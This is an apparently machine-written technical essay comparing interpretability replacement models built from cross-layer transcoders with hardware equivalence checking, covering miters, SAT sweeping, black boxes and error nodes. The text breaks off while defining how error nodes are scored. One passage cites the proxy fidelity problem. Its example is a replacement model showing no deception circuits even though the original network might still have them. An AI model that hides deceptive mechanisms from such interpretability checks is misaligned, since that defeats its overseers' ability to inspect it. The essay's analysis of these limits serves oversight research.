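# Checking an interpretable replacement model against the original neural network, as chip designers check equivalence

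## The original network, its interpretable stand-in and the question of equivalence

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Such networks are hard to read directly, so researchers often study a stand-in. They replace some of the original network's components with more readable ones trained to imitate them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, calls the result a replacement model.

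Whether a finding about a replacement model also holds for the original network depends on how closely the two agree. Chip designers have a similar problem when they rework a circuit to make it smaller or faster. They have to show that the new design still does what the old one did, which they call equivalence checking. Ameisen and colleagues compare their method to earlier work on proxy models and causal abstraction. They don't make the comparison with hardware, but it is useful because chip designers have had to define what "the same" means.

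### How a transformer predicts the next token

The original networks are mostly language models built as transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. The 18-layer research model in *Circuit Tracing* also has a special "Caps Lock" token, so its output for the acronym DAG is the lower-case token "dag".

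Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, which are the model's prediction of the next token. After "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%.

Between the tokens and the logits, the model keeps one vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. It starts out as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself, and every layer then adds something to it in two steps. Write $r^{\ell-1}$ for the stream as it leaves layer $\ell-1$. Then layer $\ell$ computes

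$$x^{\ell} = r^{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}^{\ell}(r^{\ell-1}), \qquad y^{\ell} = \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x^{\ell}), \qquad r^{\ell} = x^{\ell} + y^{\ell}.$$

The first step is attention, which moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over the token positions, its attention pattern, and adds to the stream a mixture of information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The second step is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately:

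$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the stream to a longer vector whose entries are the neurons. The function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately (ReLU, a common choice, sets negative values to zero), and $W_2$ maps the result back to the size of the stream. The vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants learned in training. These formulas leave out normalisation, which rescales the stream at several points in a transformer.

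Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the residual stream at any layer is the embedding plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far. An MLP therefore affects the rest of the network only through the vector $y^{\ell}$ that it adds, so any other component that produced the same vector from the same input could replace it.

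### From neurons to features

Neurons are hard to use as the units of an explanation, even though $\sigma$ acts on each one separately, because many are polysemantic. A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to several unrelated things, so a label such as "the basketball neuron" would be wrong much of the time. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, citing work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

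The first widely used remedy was the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a small network that researchers train on the activations at one place in the model, say the residual stream after a certain layer. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer vector $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ from the few entries that are not. Training minimises the average of

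$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, the second is the sum of the absolute values in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the passages of text on which it is most active, and a good share of features turn out to have a recognisable theme.

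An SAE describes a vector, though, and leaves open how the model computed it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why this matters for anyone who wants to trace a computation through an MLP: a typical SAE feature is a combination of a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the resulting circuit is too big to read. They explored transcoders instead. A transcoder takes the *input* of an MLP and learns to produce its *output*, by way of a wide layer of sparse features:

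$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}}.$$

A transcoder's training loss is the same as an SAE's, except that $\hat{y}$ has to match $y$, the true MLP output. This lets the transcoder replace the MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and readability.

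How much a transcoder improves on plain neurons is still in dispute. Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with the model's own neurons, with all the weakly active ones set to zero, and the transcoders did clearly better on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability scores. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports less favorable results for six transcoders trained on Google's Gemma 3 models. It compares Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. On late layers, the transcoders matched the MLP's Jacobian less well than a sparse selection of neurons did, by 0.1 to 0.2 on a cosine scale where 1 is perfect alignment. Nearly all of the transcoders' alignment came from features that were close copies of single neurons. The two results are compatible, since a component can reproduce a vector well and still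 respond differently when its input changes. But they suggest that readability is a stronger reason to use transcoders than fidelity.

### The cross-layer transcoder

When each layer has its own transcoder, the same feature tends to appear repeatedly. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes how a feature that becomes active at one layer keeps influencing later ones, and each layer's transcoder learns its own version of it. The original network may be part of the cause, because in many transformers the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so older information fades in relative terms unless later layers amplify it.

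The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) deals with this by letting a feature contribute to many layers at once. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In the notation of Ameisen and colleagues, the feature activations at layer $\ell$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}).$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is the encoder matrix, with one row per feature. Each row holds the direction in the stream to which that feature responds. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise:

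$$\text{JumpReLU}(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Training sets the threshold $\tau$ along with the other parameters. Weak, ambiguous responses below $\tau$ become zero, while stronger ones keep their full size.

The decoder then reconstructs the MLP output at layer $\ell$ from the features of that layer and every earlier one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

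The matrix $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ contains the vectors that features that read from layer $\ell'$ use to write to layer $\ell$. For example, the reconstruction at layer 3 is $W_{dec}^{1 \to 3}a^1 + W_{dec}^{2 \to 3}a^2 + W_{dec}^{3 \to 3}a^3$. A feature can therefore have a different output vector for each layer it writes to.

The training loss has two parts. The first is the reconstruction error, summed over all $L$ layers:

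$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2.$$

The second is a penalty that keeps the features sparse:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c \cdot \|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

$N$ is the number of features per layer, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all that feature's output vectors. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, the overall weight of the penalty, and $c$, which sets how sharply the penalty rises. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts the active features, and a very active feature adds little more to it than a moderately active one. The activation is multiplied by the length of the output vectors because training could otherwise lower the penalty with no gain in sparsity, by shrinking every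 activation and enlarging the output vectors to compensate.

Other papers change this design. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training CLTs, adds a constant vector inside the encoder. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), on image models, adds a third loss term to revive features that never become active. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) replaces the threshold with a rule that keeps only the largest activations, with a single limit on their number shared across layers.

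CLTs are large. A CLT for a model with $L$ layers needs $L$ encoder matrices and $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices. The 18-layer model has MLPs in only 17 of its layers, so its CLT needs 17 encoder matrices and 153 decoder matrices. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. Their largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, they used 30 million features, with 235 active on average, and the error was 21.7%. Smaller projects can use existing transcoders or CLTs, which the software package *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists for several open models, including Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

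The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gives shorter explanations than per-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. But the per-layer version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, and the CLT's explanation left this out. If the original network does work that way, the CLT produces the right vectors through a different computation.

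### Building the replacement model

To get from a CLT to a replacement model, researchers run the original network with one substitution. A forward pass goes like this:

1. Turn the tokens into embeddings, as the original does.
2. At each layer, apply the original's attention heads to the current residual stream.
3. Apply the CLT encoder to the result to get that layer's feature activations.
4. Add the reconstruction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ to the stream where the original would add the MLP output $y^{\ell}$.
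5. After the last layer, compute the logits as the original does.

The replacement model keeps the original's attention heads, with the same weights, and no CLT feature explains why a head attends where it does. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues where this matters a great deal, the prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The features show that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but they don't show how attention found the word that had followed "Aunt" the first time. Even with the same weights, the heads' attention patterns can differ from the original's on the same prompt, because their input already contains the CLT's errors.

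The same problem affects the encoders. Researchers train a CLT on activations from the original network, but in the replacement model it receives activations that its own earlier reconstructions have altered. An error at layer 2 changes the input at layer 3, and errors can build up in later layers.

Ameisen and colleagues measured the combined effect by checking how often the two models give the same most likely next token. With their largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the two agreed 50% of the time. The test used short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, and was limited to fairly hard cases, where the original predicts the right token with less than 80% confidence. Easier tokens would presumably have raised the score. Barez and colleagues add that the passages were short and resembled the CLT's training data, that the model was small, and that a match on the top token is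 a coarse measure. It does not distinguish a near tie from a completely different prediction when the models disagree.

### What has to hold between the two

Suppose a researcher traces the Michael Jordan prompt and finds that features for his name activate features for basketball, which raise the logit for "basketball". This finding describes the stand-in, and it applies to the original only if some relation holds between the two models. Low reconstruction error alone does not guarantee that relation. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a CLT with zero error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function and could make large errors on other inputs.

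Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. In their example, researchers search a replacement model for circuits that produce deception and find none. They cannot conclude that the original has none, since two networks can give the same outputs through different internal mechanisms.

A chip designer would begin by wiring the two designs into a miter, a circuit that feeds both the same input and reports any difference between their outputs. For neural networks, researchers must first decide what counts as a difference by choosing a relation and its tolerance: equal logits, logits within some distance of each other, or only the same top token. They must also choose the input domain, the set of prompts the claim covers, and decide whether to run the replacement model as it stands or add back what the CLT missed at each layer, as so-called error nodes. The 50% figure is for matching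 top tokens on short Pile passages where the original is right but unsure, with no error nodes added. If researchers add the error nodes for one prompt and hold attention patterns and normalisation at the original's values, the two models agree exactly on that prompt, by construction.

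## How equivalence checking works in chip design

Engineers describe a chip in a hardware language such as Verilog, which resembles a programming language. A synthesis tool turns the description into a network of logic gates. Engineers and other tools then rework that network. Any of these steps can introduce a mistake that testing misses. *Reasoning about High-Level Constructs in Hardware/Software Formal Verification* (Long, 2017) gives the example of an error in Intel's floating-point unit that led to a recall costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

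Equivalence checking compares the reworked design with a version the engineers already trust, which they call the golden or reference design. Morini, Coward and colleagues describe two common sources for this reference in *Automating Datapath Verification and Bug Correction via Equality Saturation*. Some teams have a developer write a plain version from the specification without talking to the circuit's designer, so that the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. Others reuse a trusted version from an earlier project.

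### From two designs to one question

An equivalence checker must first match the corresponding parts of the two designs. *EquivFusion*, a tool by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, pairs inputs and outputs by name. If their number, names or types don't match, it stops with an error before checking equivalence.

Registers, the small memories that hold values from one tick of the chip's clock to the next, also need partners in the other design. If every register has one, the checker can analyze a single tick instead of a sequence of ticks. It treats the value a register holds as an extra input and the value it will hold next as an extra output. This leaves combinational logic, whose outputs depend only on the present inputs. If both designs start in the same state and the checker proves that partnered registers always receive the same next value, the designs will be in the same state after the first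 tick, and so after every later tick.

This also breaks a large design into smaller pieces. Kuehlmann, an early contributor to the field, describes a series of separate checks, one for each output and each next-state function. Engineers call each piece a logic cone. Design & Reuse's *Issues lurk behind formal equivalence checking* defines a logic cone as logic bounded by registers, ports or black boxes.

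For each piece, the checker builds a miter, a construction that Biere (2024) credits to a 1993 paper by Brand. Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues (2006), in *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking*, set out the steps:

1. Connect each pair of matching inputs, so that both designs always receive the same values.
2. Feed each pair of matching outputs into an XOR gate, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same.
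3. Combine all the XOR gates with an OR, which gives 1 if any of them does.

The miter has a single output, and the designs are equivalent if that output is 0 for every possible input. The checker uses a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, to look for an input that makes the output 1. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the designs are equivalent. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample, and an engineer can run it through both designs to locate the bug. The solver can also run out of time, and Morini and colleagues note that such inconclusive results are very common in practice.

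### A worked example

Take a reference design that computes $f = x \wedge (y \vee z)$ and a revised design that computes $g = (x \wedge y) \vee (x \wedge z)$, where $\wedge$ means AND and $\vee$ means OR. Give every internal wire a name:

$$p = y \vee z, \quad f = x \wedge p, \quad q = x \wedge y, \quad r = x \wedge z, \quad g = q \vee r, \quad m = f \oplus g.$$

Here $\oplus$ means XOR, so $m$ is the output of the miter. Most solvers need each gate as a set of clauses, which are short statements joined by OR that must all hold. With $\neg$ for NOT, the gate $q = x \wedge y$ becomes

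$$(\neg q \vee x) \wedge (\neg q \vee y) \wedge (\neg x \vee \neg y \vee q).$$

The first two clauses force $x$ and $y$ to be 1 whenever $q$ is 1, and the last forces $q$ to be 1 whenever both $x$ and $y$ are. The checker translates the other gates in the same way, adds the constraint $m = 1$, and gives the resulting formula to the solver.

If $m = 1$, then $f$ and $g$ differ. Suppose $f = 1$ and $g = 0$. Then $x = 1$, $p = 1$, and $q = r = 0$. Since $x = 1$, $q = 0$ implies $y = 0$, and $r = 0$ implies $z = 0$. But then $p = 0$, which is a contradiction. Now suppose $f = 0$ and $g = 1$. Then $q$ or $r$ is 1, so $x = 1$ and at least one of $y$ and $z$ is 1. That makes $f = 1$, which is also a contradiction. Therefore no input makes $m = 1$, and the designs are equivalent.

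If the designer had mistakenly used XOR instead of the last OR, the revised design would compute $g' = q \oplus r$. The solver would then return $x = y = z = 1$, where $f = 1$ and $g' = 0$. This is the only one of the eight inputs on which $f$ and $g'$ differ.

An engineer could check a circuit with three inputs by trying all eight combinations. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ input combinations, or about 18 billion billion. The solver doesn't try them one by one, because each deduction rules out many at once.

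### Cut points and internal equivalences

Deduction can still take far too long. Mishchenko and colleagues point out that the problem is co-NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every circuit, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Checkers handle industrial designs mainly by finding places inside the two circuits that always carry the same value.

The usual method is SAT sweeping. The checker simulates the miter on random inputs and groups together the wires whose values have matched so far. Working from the inputs towards the outputs, it then uses the solver to check whether any input makes two wires in a group differ. If none does, the checker merges the two wires. If the solver finds one, the checker simulates that input too, which often splits other groups. Mishchenko and colleagues also simulated the inputs that differ from it by one bit. This roughly halved the number of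 failed matches, where the solver finds that two wires differ, on circuits where they took up most of the time.

A place where the two designs match is a cut point. Once the checker has proved that two wires are equal, it can use that fact in later queries, so each query covers only the logic between one set of cut points and the next.

In *Clausal Equivalence Sweeping*, Biere, Fazekas and colleagues (2024) measured how much finding internal equivalences helps. They compared 324 circuits from a 2020 competition with exact copies of themselves, allowing 5,000 seconds for each. Their solver, Kissat, settled only 296 cases with its two methods for finding internal equivalences switched off, and all 324 with both on. When they compared each circuit with an optimised version instead, switching both methods on raised the count from 298 to 309. ABC, a specialised tool that also uses the circuit's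 structure, settled 320.

The method works less well when the two designs have little internal structure in common. Long gives the example of multiplying a number by 151. One circuit can add five shifted copies of the number ($128 + 16 + 4 + 2 + 1$), while another adds two copies and subtracts two others ($128 + 32 - 8 - 1$). Both circuits produce the same result, but few of their intermediate sums match. Long concludes that no single procedure will solve all such arithmetic problems in a practical time.

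Engineers then write a chain of intermediate designs between the reference and the revision, each only slightly different from the last, and check each neighbouring pair. Morini and colleagues automated this. For one Intel multiplier, a commercial checker had produced no answer in 24 hours, but with the chain the whole process took about a quarter of a second.

### How a bad cut reports a false mismatch

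A cut can also make equivalent designs look different. Suppose both designs contain the wires $s = x \vee y$ and $t = y \wedge z$, but the reference outputs $s \wedge t$ and the revision outputs $t$. The designs are equivalent because $t$ can be 1 only when $y$ is 1, and then $s$ is 1 too.

Suppose the checker cuts at $s$ and $t$ and treats them as free inputs. It will find that $s = 0$, $t = 1$ gives 0 in the reference and 1 in the revision, and report a mismatch. But no values of $x$, $y$ and $z$ produce that combination. To catch this false mismatch, the checker has to test whether the real inputs can produce the values in the counterexample. If they can't, it can rule out that combination or move the cut closer to the inputs.

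Agreement is more trustworthy than disagreement here because the free values include every combination the circuit can produce and some it can't. If the designs agree on all of them, they agree on every combination the circuit can produce, but a disagreement may involve only combinations it can't.

An engineer can also pair the wrong wires. In the worked example, the wire $p = y \vee z$ has no counterpart in the revised design, so pairing it with $q = x \wedge y$ would produce a mismatch even though the final outputs always agree.

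### Clock cycles and don't-care inputs

Sometimes the registers in one design have no counterparts in the other. A designer may have moved them, or split a slow calculation over several clock cycles. Engineers then use sequential equivalence checking, which compares the designs' behaviour over time. Zhu and colleagues unroll each design by copying its logic once for every clock cycle and feeding the registers of each copy into the next. This produces an ordinary combinational problem, but the proof covers only the number of cycles they unrolled. If one design takes longer than the other, they compare the results of a complete calculation.

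Here too, a solver may report a false mismatch because it started the registers in a state that the chip can never reach. According to Mishchenko and colleagues, knowing even some of the unreachable states is often enough to prove equivalence with a combinational check.

Designers also exclude some inputs on purpose. A circuit that displays a decimal digit may receive it as four bits, but only ten of the 16 possible values stand for digits. The other six are don't-cares. Designers can let the circuit do anything with them, which often allows a smaller circuit. The checker excludes them by adding a condition $C$ that is true only for the inputs that matter, then tests whether $C \wedge m$ can be 1. In the worked example, the mistaken XOR version passes if $C$ excludes inputs where $y$ and $z$ are both 1, but the result can be relied on only if those inputs never occur.

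The choice of outputs matters just as much. Zhu and colleagues compared a small dot product written in PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, with a gate-level circuit for the same operation. The two were equivalent with 8-bit outputs, but the solver found a counterexample with 32-bit outputs because the two differed in precision.

### Black boxes and unfinished designs

A checker may also have to work with a design that has missing parts, perhaps because another team hasn't finished them or because a block was left out as too hard for the solver. Scholl and Becker (2001), in *Checking Equivalence for Partial Implementations*, treated each missing part as a black box and asked whether any way of filling the boxes would make the whole design equivalent to the reference.

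If a box with output $B$ replaces the OR gate in the worked example, the revised design computes $x \wedge B$. If the box receives $y$ and $z$, putting an OR gate in it completes the design correctly. If it receives only $y$, nothing put in the box can make the design correct, because when $x = 1$ and $y = 0$ the right output depends on $z$, which the box doesn't receive.

Scholl and Becker compared several checks of increasing accuracy. The simplest gives every box output the value X, for "unknown", and follows it through the circuit. If a circuit output is a definite 0 where the reference gives 1, the design contains an error that no box could repair. But this method doesn't record where each X came from, so it evaluates a wire XORed with itself as X, even though the result is always 0. The more accurate checks keep this information.

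To compare the checks, Scholl and Becker took eight standard circuits, put 10% of the gates into boxes and made a random change outside the boxes. They repeated this hundreds of times for each circuit. The table gives the average share of changes that each check detected.

| Check | What it takes into account | One box | Five boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random inputs | unknown values, on a sample of inputs | 63% | 53% |
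| Symbolic X simulation | unknown values, on all inputs | 81% | 72% |
| Local check | which box output each unknown came from | 82% | 76% |
| Output exact check | that one set of box values must suit every output | 84% | 80% |
| Input exact check | which signals each box receives | 91% | 89% |

With one box, the last check finds every error that can be found. In the remaining 9% of cases, some possible contents of the box would cancel out the change. A pass therefore shows only that suitable contents exist, and the actual contents may still be wrong.

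How much error a box can mask depends on where it is placed. If a designer adds a box at the end, so that the output becomes $g \oplus B$, and gives it every input, then any $g$ passes because the box could contain $f \oplus g$, the difference between the designs. An error node is similar because it adds back whatever the transcoder missed.

Nopper and Scholl (2013) distinguish whether some filling of the box works (realizability) from whether every filling works (validity). Validity is much harder to satisfy, but it lets an engineer trust the design without looking in the box. Scholl and Becker showed that exact checking becomes much harder with two or more boxes. *Equivalence Checking for Partial Implementations Revisited*, by Gitina, Reimer and colleagues, later gave a sound and complete method for that case.

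### Translation validation

Compilers raise the same problem. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions and often rewrites it on the way, for example by turning a multiplication by 8 into a shift by three bits. Proving that a compiler is correct for every program is a huge task. Translation validation avoids it by using a checker to compare the output with the source program after every run. Each proof covers only the program that was just compiled.

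Morini and colleagues do something similar with circuits. Their software searches for rewrites that connect two designs, and a commercial checker then verifies every step, so a bug in the search can't lead to a false proof. Translation validation is also the more realistic approach for transcoders, because nobody can show that training always produces a faithful transcoder, but researchers can check a particular one after training.

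### What corresponds to what

The parts of a hardware check have rough counterparts in interpretability. A difference network (third row) computes how far apart the outputs of two neural networks are.

| Chip design | Interpretability | Where the comparison is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Reference design | Original network | Engineers trust the reference to be right. The original network sets the standard even where it is wrong. |
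| Revised design | Replacement model | Engineers and tools rework a circuit deliberately. Training produces the transcoders. |
| Miter | Difference network | A miter gives yes or no. A difference network gives an amount. |
| Cut point | Layer boundary | Wires at a cut point are equal. The two residual streams are only close. |
| Black box | Error node | A black box could contain anything. An error node contains values measured on one prompt. |
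| Don't-care | Excluded input | A designer can often prove that an input never occurs. Users can type any prompt. |

Parts of this comparison have been published, but the full comparison, with a transcoder-based replacement model as the revised design, does not seem to have been. *AMITE* (2020) comes close to the hardware setting. It compares an "original network" with a "network under test", which may be a hardware copy, and counts them as equivalent if their outputs are close enough for every input in a given interval. In *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) check whether two trained networks are equivalent, as a miter is used to check two circuits, and their solver returns either a proof or a counterexample. Within interpretability, *BlockCert* (2025) certifies extracted mechanisms one transformer block at a time, which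 resembles checking between cut points. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, uses a solver to check small circuits from transformers against a symbolic reference program.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares replacement models to model organisms in biology, such as the mice that researchers study to learn about people. This comparison raises the proxy fidelity problem again, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

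Two hardware designs can pass an equivalence check even if they use different algorithms. Zhu and colleagues, for example, proved that a C++ program using bubble sort is equivalent to a circuit using bitonic sort, a very different algorithm. This is usually harmless in chip design, because the point of a redesign is to get the same answers in a better way. But if a replacement model differed from the original network like this, an interpretability researcher would learn the wrong algorithm from it.

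### Why circuits are easier to compare

Wires in a digital circuit carry only 0 or 1, so it is clear what it means for two outputs to be the same. Logits are numbers on a continuous scale. Computers store them as bits, so a checker could require every bit to match, but a replacement model would almost never pass. Most solvers for neural networks work with exact real or rational numbers instead of bits, which leaves a small gap between what they prove and what the computer does. Somani notes that his proofs apply to an exact version of the circuit, not to the rounded arithmetic the computer performs.

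Some chip designers accept small errors and build approximate circuits for tasks such as image processing, where a slightly wrong answer does little harm and a simpler circuit saves energy. Meng, Qian and De Micheli generate such circuits with a guaranteed limit on the largest error. Most design methods estimate the error by running the circuit on sample inputs, and Holík, Lengál and colleagues (2016) argue that this isn't precise enough for complex circuits. The 50% agreement that Ameisen and colleagues measured is also an estimate from samples.

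Synthesis tools change a circuit through rules that preserve its function, such as the distributive law that turns $f$ into $g$ in the worked example. Engineers therefore expect the two designs to be equal, and they run the check to catch bugs. Researchers can expect a transcoder to differ from the original, so a strict equivalence check would almost certainly return a counterexample, and they would learn nothing new from it.

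Neural networks can also go through known transformations. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses fixed rules to translate small transformers into programs in a simple language. If layer normalisation is treated as linear, the program gives exactly the same outputs as the network for the same inputs. But its size grows exponentially with the number of layers, and the researchers have to prune it before anyone can read it. Transcoders have readable features from the start, but they are not guaranteed to match the original network.

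The two models' internal values match exactly only up to the first MLP that a transcoder replaces, which is probably the most serious practical difference from checking circuits. The transcoder's errors affect later layers, so a checker can't merge even the attention heads that the two models share there, as it would merge identical parts of two circuits. It has to track a range of possible differences from each layer to the next.

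## Error nodes: what they restore and what they leave unexplained

A replacement model that matches the original's top token only half the time is unreliable for tracing the original's computation. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt they study and correct it with numbers recorded from the original.

### Building a model for one prompt

For a prompt $p$, the construction has three steps:

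1. Run the original network on $p$. Record its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators (the numbers by which each normalisation step divides the stream) and, at every layer $\ell$ and token position $c$, the stream $x^{\ell}_c$ and the MLP output $y^{\ell}_c$.
2. Feed the recorded streams to the CLT, compute its reconstructions $\hat{y}^{\ell}_c$, and store the differences $e^{\ell}_c = y^{\ell}_c - \hat{y}^{\ell}_c$. Each of these vectors becomes an error node.
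3. Run the replacement model on $p$ with the recorded patterns and denominators, adding $\hat{y}^{\ell}_c + e^{\ell}_c$ wherever the original adds $y^{\ell}_c$.

The result matches the original exactly. Both models start from the same token embeddings. At the first layer, the same attention weights move the same information, so the CLT reads the same stream as in step 2 and produces the same $\hat{y}$. Adding $e$ gives the true MLP output $y$, so the stream entering the next layer also matches the original. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the logits.

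This argument would work without frozen attention and normalisation, because identical streams produce identical attention patterns anyway. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators so that the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, which they can draw as an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are the token embeddings, active features, error nodes and output logits, and each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces a cause back to an error node can't trace it any further.

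Error nodes are older than CLTs. Marks and colleagues added them to circuits of SAE features, and in 2024 Dunefsky and colleagues suggested doing the same for transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which also uses transcoders, describes its error nodes as "error terms unique to the given input".

### Why any stand-in can match

The local replacement model matches the original exactly regardless of the CLT's quality. If a researcher replaced the CLT with a component that always outputs zero, each error node would contain the whole MLP output, and the match would still be exact, even though the local replacement model would have no features.

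This is possible because the error nodes store exactly as many numbers as the MLP outputs contain. The 18-layer model has MLPs in 17 layers, so a ten-token prompt needs 170 error nodes, each a vector as long as the residual stream. The error nodes can therefore represent any error in the replacement model's MLP outputs, just as the black box at the end of a circuit can cancel any mistake.

A failed match would reveal a software bug, but a successful one is no evidence that the CLT is good. Ameisen and colleagues likewise warn that the exact match doesn't guarantee the two models use the same mechanisms.

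### A constant, a function or a set

What we can infer about other prompts from the match depends on how we interpret an error node. We can treat it as a constant recorded on one prompt, a function that the original network computes, or an unknown value within known limits. For example, suppose the original is $m(x) = |x|$ and the replacement is $t(x) = \text{ReLU}(x)$, which is correct for positive inputs but gives 0 for negative ones.

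| $x$ | Original $m(x)$ | Stand-in $t(x)$ | Error $m(x) - t(x)$ | Stand-in plus the constant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose a researcher records the error at $x = -1$, where it is 1, and adds it to the stand-in as a constant. The corrected stand-in, $t(x) + 1$, is right only at $x = -1$. At $x = -2$ it gives 1 instead of 2. At $x = 1$ it gives 2 instead of 1, although the uncorrected stand-in was right there.

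The local replacement model uses its error nodes in this way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. But a first-order Taylor approximation also matches the function's slope at that point, while adding a recorded constant corrects only the value. At $x = -1$, the original has slope −1 and the corrected stand-in has slope 0. A CLT's active features do respond when their inputs change, so its slopes may be much closer to the original's than in this example, but the construction doesn't guarantee a match. Researchers have to check the slopes separately with perturbation tests.

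**A function.** The error can also be recomputed for every input. In the example it is

$$e(x) = |x| - \text{ReLU}(x) = \text{ReLU}(-x),$$

and $t(x) + e(x)$ equals $|x|$ everywhere. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, define the error of an SAE in this way, as the activation minus its reconstruction. A researcher who records new error nodes for every new prompt is in effect using this function too.

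The stand-in now matches the original on every input, but this match explains nothing, because the only general way to find the error is to run the original and subtract the stand-in's output. Here the error, $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, is simple enough that a researcher could remove it by adding $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ to the stand-in as a second feature, but nobody has a readable formula for the error in a transformer.

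**A bounded set.** On inputs between −2 and 2, the error always lies in $[0, 2]$. Therefore

$$\text{ReLU}(x) \le |x| \le \text{ReLU}(x) + 2 \quad \text{for every } x \in [-2, 2].$$

This covers every input in the range and can be used without running the original again. If a property holds for every error in the set, it holds for the original. The converse can fail, because the set also includes much that the original never does. For example, the inequality proves that $|x|$ is never negative, but it doesn't prove that $|x|$ is at most 2. That is also true on this range, but at $x = 2$ the inequality allows anything from 2 to 4.

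The claim must also include the input range it covers, because at $x = -3$ the error is 3, which is outside the set. Splitting the range makes the claim tighter, because the error is exactly 0 for inputs from 0 to 2 and all the uncertainty comes from negative inputs.

Only the bounded set gives the kind of guarantee a chip designer would want. Published attribution graphs use recorded constants, so their local replacement model is equivalent to the original only on the prompt where those constants were recorded.

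### Scoring the error nodes

Since the match is automatic, Ameisen and colleagues need another way to tell a good CLT from a bad one. They measure how much of the influence in an attribution graph passes through features and how much comes from error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* writes out the formulas. Let $A_{v,u}$ be the edge weight from node $u$ to node $v$. The first step is to drop the signs and turn the weights into shares, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1:

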